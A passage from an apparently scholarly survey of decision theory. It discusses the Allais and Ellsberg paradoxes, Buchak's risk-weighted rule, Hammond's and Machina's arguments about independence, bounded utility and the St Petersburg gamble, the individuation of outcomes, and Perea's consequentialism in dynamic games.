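Savage at first had the common preferences, but decided on reflection that they were a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes the analogy Savage used. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. The price of the car made the same trade look smaller, and Savage thought the 89% column distorts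 judgment in a similar way. The analogy will persuade someone who, on reflection, sees her two choices as the same trade, but it gives someone who has thought it over and still values certainty no reason to change her preferences.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example raises a similar problem for probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. For a prize of $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in both of its bets, so no probability function fits both preferences.

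### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Lara Buchak's theory, published in 2013, permits Allais's pattern without changing the description of the outcomes. Put the outcomes of a gamble in order from worst to best. The agent is sure of at least the worst, so its utility counts in full. Each step up to a better outcome then counts in proportion to r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses her attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

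U(worse) + r(p) × (U(better) − U(worse)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that r(p) = p² and utility equals money in pounds. An even chance of £100 is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the agent would rather have £30 for certain, even though the gamble pays £50 on average.

An expected-utility maximiser could make the same choice if each extra pound mattered less to her than the one before. If U were the square root of the money, £30 would score about 5.5 and the gamble 5. The theories come apart over Allais's gambles. Let U be 0 for nothing, 1 for a million and 2 for five million, and keep r(p) = p²:

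| | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

The agent prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. She loses 0.0199 when her chance of at least a million falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Buchak's axioms are essentially Savage's, with a weaker principle in place of the sure-thing principle. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) prefer a rival theory, partly because Buchak's violates the plausible requirement that an agent who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting a coin decide between them. With r(p) = p², the agent is indifferent between £25 and an even chance of £100. If a coin decides which of these she gets, she has a 75% chance of at least £25 and a 25% chance of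 £100. She values this gamble at 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = £18.75, so she would pay more than £6 to avoid the coin toss.

### Hammond's derivation of independence

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) gives the main defence of independence. The argument concerns behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams of problems that unfold in stages. At some points the agent chooses, and at others chance determines what happens next. A norm specifies which options are acceptable at each choice point, and it always allows at least one. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the argument's three premises.

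Under the unrestricted domain condition, the norm applies to every finite tree we could construct from the outcomes in question. Hammond's reason is that a complete theory should handle any problem that might arise, including hypothetical ones.

Consistency means that what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the decision tree still ahead. Hammond calls this almost tautological, since an agent who has reached that point no longer faces any other part of the tree.

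Consequentialism requires that if two decision trees make the same prospects available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same prospects in both. This goes further than saying that only outcomes matter, because it also makes the order of choices and chance events irrelevant.

Allais's gambles show how the premises work together. In one decision tree, there is an 89% chance that the agent receives $1 million. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A second tree is the same, except that she receives nothing in the 89% case.

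1. At the choice point, exactly the same things lie ahead in both trees. By consistency, if only the safe option is acceptable in one tree, only the safe option is acceptable in the other.
2. In the first tree, planning to play safe amounts to gamble 1, and planning to take the risk amounts to gamble 2. In the second tree, the same plans amount to gambles 3 and 4.
3. By consequentialism, a direct choice between gambles 1 and 2 must match what she would do in the first tree, and a direct choice between gambles 3 and 4 must match what she would do in the second.
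4. So if she chooses gamble 1 over gamble 2, she must choose gamble 3 over gamble 4.

Because the domain is unrestricted, we can repeat this argument with any prospects and probabilities, so independence holds in general. Hammond's premises also imply a complete and transitive ranking, which we can show by splitting a choice among three options into two stages.

The completeness is weaker than it looks. Grilo (2026, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*) accepts, in the comments on a summary of the argument, that it holds only "as if". Because the norm always permits at least one option, two careers that Patricia cannot compare are treated as equally good. Since a small rise in salary in one career would not settle her choice, the ranking would then be intransitive, so the premises exclude her behaviour. But they exclude it by assuming consistency, which Thornley's rule deliberately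 violates by making what Patricia may accept depend on what she has already turned down. Someone satisfied with that rule will not find consistency tautological.

Gustafsson gives a separate argument that Allais's pattern leads to losses. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent chooses between gambles 1 and 2 or between gambles 3 and 4, and that gambles 1 and 4 each cost a dollar. If she still prefers gambles 1 and 4 despite the charge, she pays the dollar however the coin lands. Her overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, less a dollar in every case. A plan to take gambles 2 and 3 instead would have given her the same chances without the charge.

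An agent who follows Buchak's rule and foresees her own choices can also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose she has to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and someone offers to tell her first whether the draw falls in the 89% column. If she learns that it does not, she will choose a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth about 1.65 to her, over a certain $1 million, which is worth 1. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing gamble 2, which is worth 0.9901 to her, when she could have had gamble 1, which is worth 1. She would pay a small amount not to be told. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser always welcomes free evidence that might affect her decision. Buchak defends refusing the information by arguing that what is rational for finding out the truth can differ from what is rational for getting what one wants.

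### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that only what lies ahead matters. (Many economists call this assumption "consequentialism", although in Hammond's terms it is consistency.) On Machina's view, an agent who violates independence has already borne the risks on the branches that did not occur, and those risks may still affect what she now prefers, much as dinner affects what one wants for dessert.

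This agent can keep Allais's preferences and carry out her plans. At the choice point, she plays safe in the tree where she had an 89% chance of a million and takes the risk in the tree where she had an 89% chance of nothing. She also escapes Gustafsson's charge, because at the start she sees that the plan of taking gambles 2 and 3 gives her the same chances without the dollar, and after the coin lands she judges her options in light of the whole plan.

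Critics of this approach ask what it could mean to stick to a plan against one's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if an agent values keeping to her resolutions, the outcomes should reflect this, and so should her preferences at the time. This objection works against an agent who prefers the risky option when she chooses but takes the safe one to keep to her plan. It is weaker against Machina, whose agent prefers the safe option at that point, given the risks she has run.

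Hammond also has a reply to that version. If past risks or resolutions matter to the agent, they belong in the description of the consequences. The two choice points then offer different consequences, so consistency no longer requires the same choice at both. This reply preserves the premises, but it also allows the agent to choose gambles 1 and 4, so a supporter of Machina could accept it without changing how she behaves.

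A more practical difficulty is deciding which past risks count. If any risk on a branch that did not occur may matter, an agent choosing a pension might have to consider the accidents she could have had as a child. Two people with the same tastes and the same options could rationally choose differently because one once held a losing lottery ticket. Machina's view needs a limit on how far back to look, and any limit will seem arbitrary without a reason why recent risks still matter and older ones do not.

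In the 2022 paper, Hammond bases the argument on regret over mistakes that the agent could have foreseen, as in Savage's story of the car radio. He proves that an agent can avoid such regret in every finite tree only if her preferences satisfy independence. But he still assumes that what is regrettable depends only on the available consequences, and someone who thinks that past risks matter has no reason to grant that.

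One can also reject the premise that the shape of the tree is irrelevant. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, considers people who care about when they learn the result of a gamble, perhaps because they enjoy hoping. Two lotteries can have the same final probabilities but different waiting times. Faria uses a model by Kreps and Porteus in which utility depends on when the agent learns the result as well as on consequences. An agent in this model carries out her plans but does not treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same odds. Faria recommends the model for contexts where time and hope matter, but thinks the simpler standard theory may be preferable for decisions made all at once.

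### Is anything too important to gamble?

Hammond's three premises do not yield a utility function by themselves. Suppose the doctor always maximises the probability that Ann lives, and considers Bob's chances only to break ties. She would give Ann the drug even if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving Ann and was certain to save Bob. Hammond uses a ranking of this form to show that an agent can satisfy all three premises, and therefore independence, although no U represents her preferences. Continuity excludes such rankings, and Hammond adds it as a fourth premise to derive expected utility.

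Continuity can seem unreasonable when one outcome is terrible. Most people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. This shows that people will accept some risk of death for a small gain, but not that an agent who never would is irrational.

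Some philosophers defend rankings that violate continuity for catastrophic risks, as a way to make the precautionary principle precise. Stefánsson (2024) objects that these rankings are too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees. For example, if avoiding deaths from a disease has absolute priority, the slightest reduction in expected deaths outweighs any benefit of another kind. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025, and the dispute continues.

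### The St Petersburg gamble

An agent who accepts all the axioms still has to decide whether her utilities have an upper limit. The classic problem is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The gamble pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the average payoff:

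½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

A ticket's expected payout is infinite. Wedgwood observes in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that an agent who maximised expected money would pay any price for a ticket, although half of all tickets pay only $2.

Part of the answer is that U need not be proportional to money. If every doubling of the prize adds one unit, so that $2 is worth 1, $4 is worth 2 and $8 is worth 3, the gamble has an expected utility of 2 and the agent would pay up to $4. But this U has no upper limit, so we can raise the prizes until heads on the kth toss is worth 2ᵏ units of utility, which makes the expected utility infinite again. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Karl Menger was the first to observe, in 1934, that avoiding the paradox requires a bounded U, one that stays between two fixed numbers.

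Savage's axioms require U to be bounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces this requirement to two features of Savage's set-up. There is an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events that the agent does not rule out, and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. We can see why these features matter by supposing that U has no upper limit.

1. Take such a sequence of events, each with some probability above zero.
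2. For each event, pick an outcome so good that its utility multiplied by the event's probability is at least 1. We can always do this if U has no upper limit.
3. Some act yields each of these outcomes in its own event. Its expected utility is at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.
4. Now replace the outcome in the first event with a better one. The agent must prefer the improved act, but its expected utility is infinite too. U therefore fails to represent her preferences.

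The same argument with very bad outcomes shows that U must have a lower limit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require either limit, because it concerns lotteries with finitely many prizes, which always have finite expected utility.

How much this shows about rationality depends on why we accept the two features. Wedgwood distinguishes axioms of coherence, such as transitivity, from axioms of structure, which supply enough options for the proof to work. A person can maximise expected utility without satisfying the axioms of structure. One axiom of structure requires every assignment of outcomes to states to be an act, which is how we got hot-weather lemonade on a cold day. An agent could therefore keep an unbounded U and decline to rank acts with infinite expectations. She would then have no guidance if someone offered her a St Petersburg ticket, or if she thought a real decision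 had a small chance of similar payoffs.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Robert Aumann's more direct argument for a limit. If U has no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some prize is so great that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even though the result would be far worse if she lost. Aumann found this unacceptable.

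Limiting U also causes a problem. Suppose the doctor's U can never exceed 100, saving a million lives scores 99, and saving nobody scores 0. She would rather save a million people for certain than take any gamble with a 2% risk of saving nobody, even if the gamble would otherwise save everyone alive. The gamble's expected utility is at most 0.98 × 100 = 98. Anyone who thinks each additional life saved matters as much as the one before will find this hard to accept.

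Recent work looks for ways to do without the limit on U. In the framework of *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, the value of an act can have a second part, besides its ordinary expectation, that captures the unbounded payoffs. The paper compares this part to a bubble. If preferences meet a further coherence condition, the second part disappears and ordinary expected utility remains, even when U is unbounded. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) instead proposes axioms like Savage's for utilities outside the real numbers.

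*Surreal Decisions* (2021) deals with outcomes of infinite value, such as the heaven of Pascal's Wager. If we just add "infinity" to the real numbers, a coin toss between infinite utility and 0 has the same expectation as a toss between infinite utility and 10,000, although the second is clearly better. The surreal numbers include many infinite numbers of different sizes and obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so with surreal utilities the second toss has the higher expectation.

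An agent with infinite utilities does not have to make the choice that Aumann rejected. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out that a long and happy life could have infinite utility, perhaps the highest there is, and then no prize would justify staking that life on a tiny chance of winning it. But if ordinary goods have only finite utility, an agent with these values would give up any amount of them for the slightest increase in her chance of such a life.

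## What counts as an outcome

Axioms such as transitivity and independence apply only once we have decided which outcomes are the same. An agent has reversed its preference between x and y only if x and y are the same outcomes on both occasions. Similarly, Allais's choices no longer conflict with independence if getting nothing after turning down a certain million counts as a different outcome from getting nothing otherwise. The axioms do not settle which differences make two outcomes distinct, a choice called the individuation of outcomes.

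### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen imagines a guest offered fruit from a basket. She takes an apple when two remain but takes nothing when only one remains, because taking the last one would be rude.

No U defined on "nothing" and "an apple" fits both choices. The first choice requires U(nothing) to exceed U(an apple), and the second requires the reverse. The guest violates Sen's property α, which requires that an option chosen from a larger set still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this condition is more basic than transitivity, because an agent who violates it cannot be maximising any ranking of the options.

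Suppose we count "the last apple" and "an apple, with one left for someone else" as different outcomes. If U assigns 0 to the first, 2 to the second and 1 to taking nothing, the guest maximises U both times.

In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This person learns something from the extra option, so we could keep the outcomes as they were and say that the offer of cocaine makes an unpleasant evening more probable. That would not work for the apples, since the guest learns nothing about the first apple from the second.

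*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

### One dose and a coin

Suppose the doctor's drug would certainly cure either Ann or Bob, who have equal claims to it. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a similar choice with one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think it is right to hold a fair lottery. The doctor agrees, so although she is indifferent between saving Ann and saving Bob, she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them.

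In 1967, Peter Diamond used a case of this form to object to utilitarianism. In Machina's 1989 version, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children.

If "Ann saved" and "Bob saved" both have a utility of 8, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, so the doctor should not prefer it to saving Ann outright. Her preference also violates independence. If saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Ann, then replacing half of Ann's chance with an equal chance for Bob should make no difference.

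A finer description removes the conflict:

| Outcome | U |
|---|---|
| Ann saved, Bob had no chance | 8 |
| Bob saved, Ann had no chance | 8 |
| Ann saved after a fair toss | 9 |
| Bob saved after a fair toss | 9 |

The toss now has an expected utility of 9. The fine description also explains why one toss is enough. Suppose Ann wins and Bob's family asks for another toss. On the coarse description, the doctor faces the same options as before, so she should toss again, and keep tossing for as long as she has a dose to give. On the fine description, Bob has already had his chance, so a second toss would add nothing.

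Faria reports two objections that Broome considered to counting fairness as part of an outcome. The first is that fairness belongs to the process of choosing, not to its result. Broome replied that an outcome includes everything that happens in a state, before the coin lands as well as after. The second is that unfairness depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Broome replied that outcomes can have properties that depend on what would have happened, just as a ship that rots under the sea without ever burning was still flammable. According to Faria, Broome later decided that Diamond's fairness should not go into the outcomes.

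### Broome's argument that the axioms become empty

If good manners and fair tosses can be grounds for counting one outcome as two, it is hard to see what could not be. Broome developed this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument step by step in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle. But Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, and would not if he could have gone to Rome. We can therefore list two ways of staying at home, and his ranking becomes transitive:

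1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

We can do this to any cycle. If we write the rejected alternative into the description of every option, no outcome ever appears in two different choices, so nobody's choices can reveal a cycle. Broome concludes that transitivity restricts nothing unless there is some limit on fine description. He considers two:

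- We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- We may draw any distinction we like, but a rational agent must be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way.

If Maurice's fear of looking cowardly is no reason to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, the first limit counts them as one outcome and the second requires him to be indifferent between them. Under either limit, his preferences again form a cycle.

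Both limits imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with the agent's other preferences. This is a problem for followers of David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean thinks that a set of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but that no single preference is irrational on its own. Broome argues that a moderate Humean cannot accept either limit, and so has to allow any pattern of preferences among options a person could really choose between.

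### Replies to Broome

James Dreier replied in 1996 that the answer depends on whether Maurice actually cares about the difference. We can ask him to imagine a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome". If he prefers home, he does draw the distinction, and his preferences are rational. If he had not noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and did not care, they are irrational. Dreier, as Baccelli and Mongin quote him, points out that we can often make sense of someone's choices by attributing an unusual preference to her, but this does not show that she has it. On his view, transitivity rules out some patterns of preference without anyone having to judge what is worth wanting.

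Mamou objects by citing the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She prefers home to Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. As far as we know, she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever her other options were, so she fails Dreier's test although her preferences make sense. Dreier could ask her instead about the two ways of visiting Rome. Mamou thinks this would require an agent to check every possible comparison of this kind before she could call herself rational. But Mauricette only has to check the comparison she mentions in her own explanation, which seems a reasonable requirement.

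A more practical difficulty is that people may not be able to answer Dreier's question. Baccelli and Mongin think it works for a polite guest but not for someone who makes Allais's choices. She may say that she would have regretted losing a guaranteed million, but this doesn't tell us exactly which outcomes she distinguishes. The usual redescription of her choices includes her regret at winning nothing when she could have had a million, but omits the regret she might feel at taking the million when she could have won five. When Baccelli and Mongin apply formal theories of regret and disappointment to the case, they can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

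Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently. Anyone who describes a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can make that claim for the list of outcomes with one way of staying at home or for the list with two, but not for both. His preferences are irrational on the first list and rational on the second. Mamou thinks choosing the right list is a task for a separate theory of representation, so a moderate Humean can accept limits there without giving up her view of preferences. Mamou admits that Broome's challenge might succeed when it is aimed at the choice of list, which is a large concession because the challenge was to explain where the limits come from.

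Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects any substantial limit on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone irrationally prefers x to y and pays to get x. On Broome's first limit, x and y are a single outcome, so her utility function cannot represent the preference, and she violates expected utility theory when she pays. Schwarz thinks it is better to say that she acts exactly in line with her desires, but that one of those desires is irrational. Schwarz accepts that, without limits, the model is compatible with any behaviour.

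Schwarz thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists often define utility over material goods because they want to predict what people will buy. Philosophers usually want U to represent everything an agent ultimately cares about, and a list of material goods is not the natural starting point for that.

### Objections to fine descriptions

Even a well-motivated redescription may protect an axiom in an unsatisfying way. Baccelli and Mongin complain that property α holds for the redescribed choices only because it no longer applies to them. They would prefer a theory in which the axiom, together with the guest's manners, implied what she chooses. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) offer a theory that seems promising, in which a norm first removes the forbidden options from each set and the agent chooses from the rest. But when Baccelli and Mongin restate property α for permitted options, it still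 doesn't apply, because the option chosen from the larger set is forbidden in the smaller one.

The restated property does rule out some choices in other cases. Suppose the basket holds plenty of apples, pears and plums, and the guest takes an apple. If the host then removes the plums and she takes a pear, she violates the property, because her manners allowed her to take either an apple or a pear both times.

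Faria sometimes prefers to keep outcomes coarse and add detail elsewhere in the model. Certainty, for example, is a feature of Allais's gamble 1 as a whole, because every column contains a million, and writing "certain" in each cell obscures this. Fine descriptions can also make behaviour harder to predict. If "a million for certain" and "a million" are unrelated outcomes, seeing someone choose one gives us little basis for predicting what she will do when offered the other. Faria takes these points as reasons to prefer a model with a separate term for risk or time when the agent cares about those, not as a refutation of redescription.

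In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek argues that redescribing outcomes cannot reconcile Machina's mother with consequentialism. Verbeek attributes two assumptions to consequentialists: that considerations irrelevant to the agent's values should not affect her choices, and that choices should be forward-looking. The mother's preferences violate one or the other, and Verbeek argues that describing outcomes as fair or unfair is incompatible with consequentialism. Since the two assumptions exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, Verbeek concludes that rationality cannot require these assumptions.

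This objection works if U scores only what happens after a choice, because once the coin has landed, the toss is in the past and cannot count. But U can also score whole world-histories, which include the toss. An agent with such a U gives up the assumption that only the future matters, but she still ranks her acts only by their outcomes, so she satisfies decision-theoretic consequentialism.

### Putting attitudes to risk into outcomes

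The same strategy might bring Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which can give worse results more weight than their probabilities alone would, within expected utility theory. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. The method, which Pettigrew set out in a 2014 blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, assigns utilities to pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the act that produced it.

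The agent with r(p) = p² values an even chance of £100 at 25. Buchak's theory reaches this value by giving £100 a utility of 100 and a weight of 0.25. Pettigrew uses the ordinary probability of 0.5 as the weight and lowers the utility to 50, which also yields 25. On Pettigrew's account, £100 won in the gamble is a different outcome from £100 for certain, and the agent values it less.

Buchak argued that any such redescription faces a dilemma. If outcome-act pairs can have any utilities, far too many utility functions fit the agent's preferences, and so does any probability function, because no pair belongs to two acts. But rules strict enough to prevent this seemed to produce contradictions. In the version she considered, the utility assigned to a result depends on its rank from worst to best, and tied results can be ranked in either order. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts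 that Pettigrew has escaped the dilemma. He treats tied results together and uses a fixed formula to derive each pair's utility from the utility of getting the same outcome for certain.

Buchak also objected that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and that these pairs mix means with ends. Pettigrew answers with an example from Bernard Williams. It isn't irrational to think a prisoner's death is worse if you kill the prisoner yourself than if a firing squad does. Someone who thinks this already judges an outcome partly by the act that led to it.

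But Buchak finds a further problem, which is that the new utilities do not rank the pairs in a stable way. We can see this in Allais's gamble 2, which gives a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. With r(p) = p², Pettigrew's formula multiplies the three original utilities by 1.99, 1.09 and 0.10. The original utilities could be 0, 1 and 2, or equally well −1, 0 and 1, since the zero point is arbitrary:

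| Result of gamble 2 | Starting from 0, 1, 2 | Starting from −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1.99 |
| $1 million | 1.09 | 0 |
| $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both versions rank all acts the same way, but the first gives a million from gamble 2 a higher utility than five million from gamble 2, and the second gives it a lower one. If there is a fact about which of these the agent prefers, Pettigrew's utilities cannot represent it. That is a serious fault if a utility function is supposed to give higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers, but it does no harm if the numbers are only meant to recover her ranking of acts.

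### Acts that nobody could perform

Describing outcomes in fine detail also adds to the impossible acts that Savage's agent has to rank. If "Ann saved after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of these acts produces it in every state, including states with no toss. Faria quotes Broome's remark that such an act "seems causally impossible", so it may not figure in anyone's preferences.

Like Wedgwood, Broome thinks an agent can maximise expected utility without ranking such acts, and he expects that a similar theorem could be proved without them. Faria notes that Broome gives no proof. Gaifman and Liu (2015) show that finite problems need only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state, but many of Savage's important results need infinitely many states.

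Faria adds that Savage's requirement brings Allais's problem back. One of the acts the agent has to rank is like gamble 2, except that its 1% chance yields plain "nothing", without regret. If she prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3, the sure-thing principle requires her to prefer this act to gamble 1. An agent who avoids gamble 2 only because of the regret can accept that, but one who would still take gamble 1 violates the principle even on the fine description. With Savage's requirement, then, the principle still rules out some preferences after redescription, but only through a comparison with an act that may be impossible.

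Jeffrey's theory doesn't need these acts, but it has no way to express what would have happened if things had gone differently. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Counterfactual desirability* that this is why it cannot easily represent Allais's and Diamond's examples. They add propositions about what would have happened, so that an agent with the preferences in those examples can maximise desirability in Jeffrey's sense, although she still does not maximise expected utility. Stefánsson (2015) uses the extended theory to explain common intuitions about the fair distribution of chances. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework in a similar way in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Their agent ranks the full set of results that the alternative decisions would have had, so she can care especially about avoiding harm or regret.

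### Slamming the door

*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) examines preferences of this kind in games with several moves. Suppose you are arguing with your friend Barbara. You can stay, leave and slam the door, or leave quietly. If you stay, Barbara will either shout at you or keep her voice down. If you leave, she will do neither. You might still want to slam the door if you believe she would have shouted, and to leave quietly if you believe she would not have.

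Whether an agent cares only about consequences depends on what counts as a consequence. Perea makes this explicit with a consequence structure, which is a set of consequences and a rule that assigns one of them to every combination of the players' strategies. A strategy is a plan for every point in the game that a player might reach. Each consequence structure belongs to one player, because it represents what that player cares about.

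Game theorists usually take the consequences to be the terminal histories, the complete sequences of moves that the players actually make. The argument with Barbara has four: you stay and she shouts, you stay and she doesn't, you slam the door, or you leave quietly. A finer structure has six consequences, because it divides each way of leaving according to what Barbara would have done if you had stayed. A structure can also be coarser, as it is for a chess player who cares only whether she wins, draws or loses.

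Your preferences depend on what you expect Barbara to do. Perea therefore gives a player a separate ranking of her strategies for each belief about the other players' strategies. Suppose the following utilities generate your rankings:

| | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave, slamming the door | 3 | 2 |
| Leave quietly | 5 | 4 |

You care only about which terminal history occurs. You seem to care also about what Barbara would have done, because slamming the door scores 3 in one column and 2 in the other, but adding 1 to every number in the second column removes this difference without changing your preferences. Whatever you believe about Barbara, the addition raises the expected utility of all three strategies by the same amount. Slamming the door now scores 3 in both columns and leaving quietly scores 5 in both, so the four terminal histories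 have utilities of 2, 1, 3 and 5.

If the 3 in the original table is changed to 6, you prefer slamming the door when Barbara would have shouted, by 6 to 5, and leaving quietly when she would not have, by 4 to 2. A utility function on the six finer consequences can produce these preferences, but one on the four terminal histories cannot, because it would have to rank slamming the door both above and below leaving quietly. Perea notes that these preferences also break Hammond's consistency condition, since your choice at the door depends on a part of the game you have already left.

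If a world-history includes only the events that occur, a function on world-histories cannot represent your preference either. The history would also have to include the fact that Barbara would have shouted.

### Two kinds of consequentialism

Perea distinguishes two ways in which a player might care only about consequences.

Under preference-based consequentialism, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities they give to the consequences under her belief. Suppose strategy s under one belief gives every consequence the same probability as strategy s′ under another, and t under the first belief likewise matches t′ under the second. Then the player must weakly prefer s to t under the first belief exactly when she weakly prefers s′ to t′ under the second.

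Utility-based consequentialism means that, whatever her beliefs, the player ranks her strategies by the expected value of the same function w, which assigns a real number to each consequence. Game theorists assume this whenever they write utilities at the ends of a game tree.

The second condition implies the first, because the expected value of w depends only on the probabilities of the consequences. Perea shows with a three-player game that the first does not imply the second.

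Player 1 begins by choosing a or b. After a, player 1 chooses c or d, while player 2 simultaneously chooses e or f. The game ends if they choose c and e, or d and f. In every other case, including after b, player 3 chooses g or h without knowing how the game got there. There are eight terminal histories, z1 to z8:

| Player 1's strategy | e and g | f and g | e and h | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
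| a, then c | z1 | z3 | z1 | z4 |
| a, then d | z5 | z2 | z6 | z2 |
| b | z7 | z7 | z8 | z8 |

Perea assumes that player 1's rankings come from some table of utilities like the one for the argument with Barbara. He also assumes that no strategy weakly dominates another, meaning that no strategy is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some.

In this game, preference-based consequentialism imposes no further restriction on player 1. No two of her strategies can lead to the same terminal history, so different strategies cannot give the same probabilities. The probabilities from any two of her strategies also determine her whole belief. For example, "a, then c" gives her probabilities for "f and g" and "f and h", while b gives her overall probabilities for g and h. Subtraction gives the other two probabilities. The condition therefore only compares a pair of strategies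 with itself under the same belief, so it holds automatically.

Utility-based consequentialism does impose a restriction. Suppose player 1 has these utilities:

| Player 1's strategy | e and g | f and g | e and h | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, then d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perea measures how strongly an agent prefers one terminal history to another by the difference between two numbers in the same column. When no strategy weakly dominates another, the agent's preferences determine these differences, apart from the choice of unit.

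1. In the "f and g" column, b and "a, then d" are equal, so z7 is exactly as good as z2.
2. In the "f and h" column they are equal again, so z2 is exactly as good as z8.
3. In the "e and g" column, b is ahead of "a, then c" by 1, so z7 is better than z1 by 1.
4. In the "e and h" column, "a, then c" is ahead of b by 1, so z1 is better than z8 by 1.

The first two comparisons imply that z7 and z8 are equally good, and the last two imply that z7 is better by 2. So no function w on terminal histories represents her preferences. For w to exist, the preference intensities of the steps from z8 to z7 must have the same sum through z2 as through z1.

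Perea concludes that assigning utilities to the ends of a game tree can require more than the original idea that only consequences matter. One could also conclude that the preference-based condition is too weak to capture that idea, because in this game it permits a player whose comparisons of terminal histories are not transitive.

### When the two notions coincide

Perea proves exactly how the two conditions differ when the consequences are terminal histories and the same background assumptions hold. Both conditions require a player to be indifferent between two strategies if she is certain that the other players will act in a way that makes those strategies lead to the same terminal history. Utility-based consequentialism also requires her preference intensities to add up across all her strategies together, while preference-based consequentialism requires this only within each pair.

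The two notions are therefore equivalent for a player who has only two strategies. A small game with two players shows why the preference-based condition makes intensities add up within a pair. Player 1 chooses a or b, and player 2 has four strategies:

| Player 1's strategy | c and e | c and f | d and e | d and f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | z1 | z1 | z2 | z2 |
| b | z3 | z4 | z3 | z4 |

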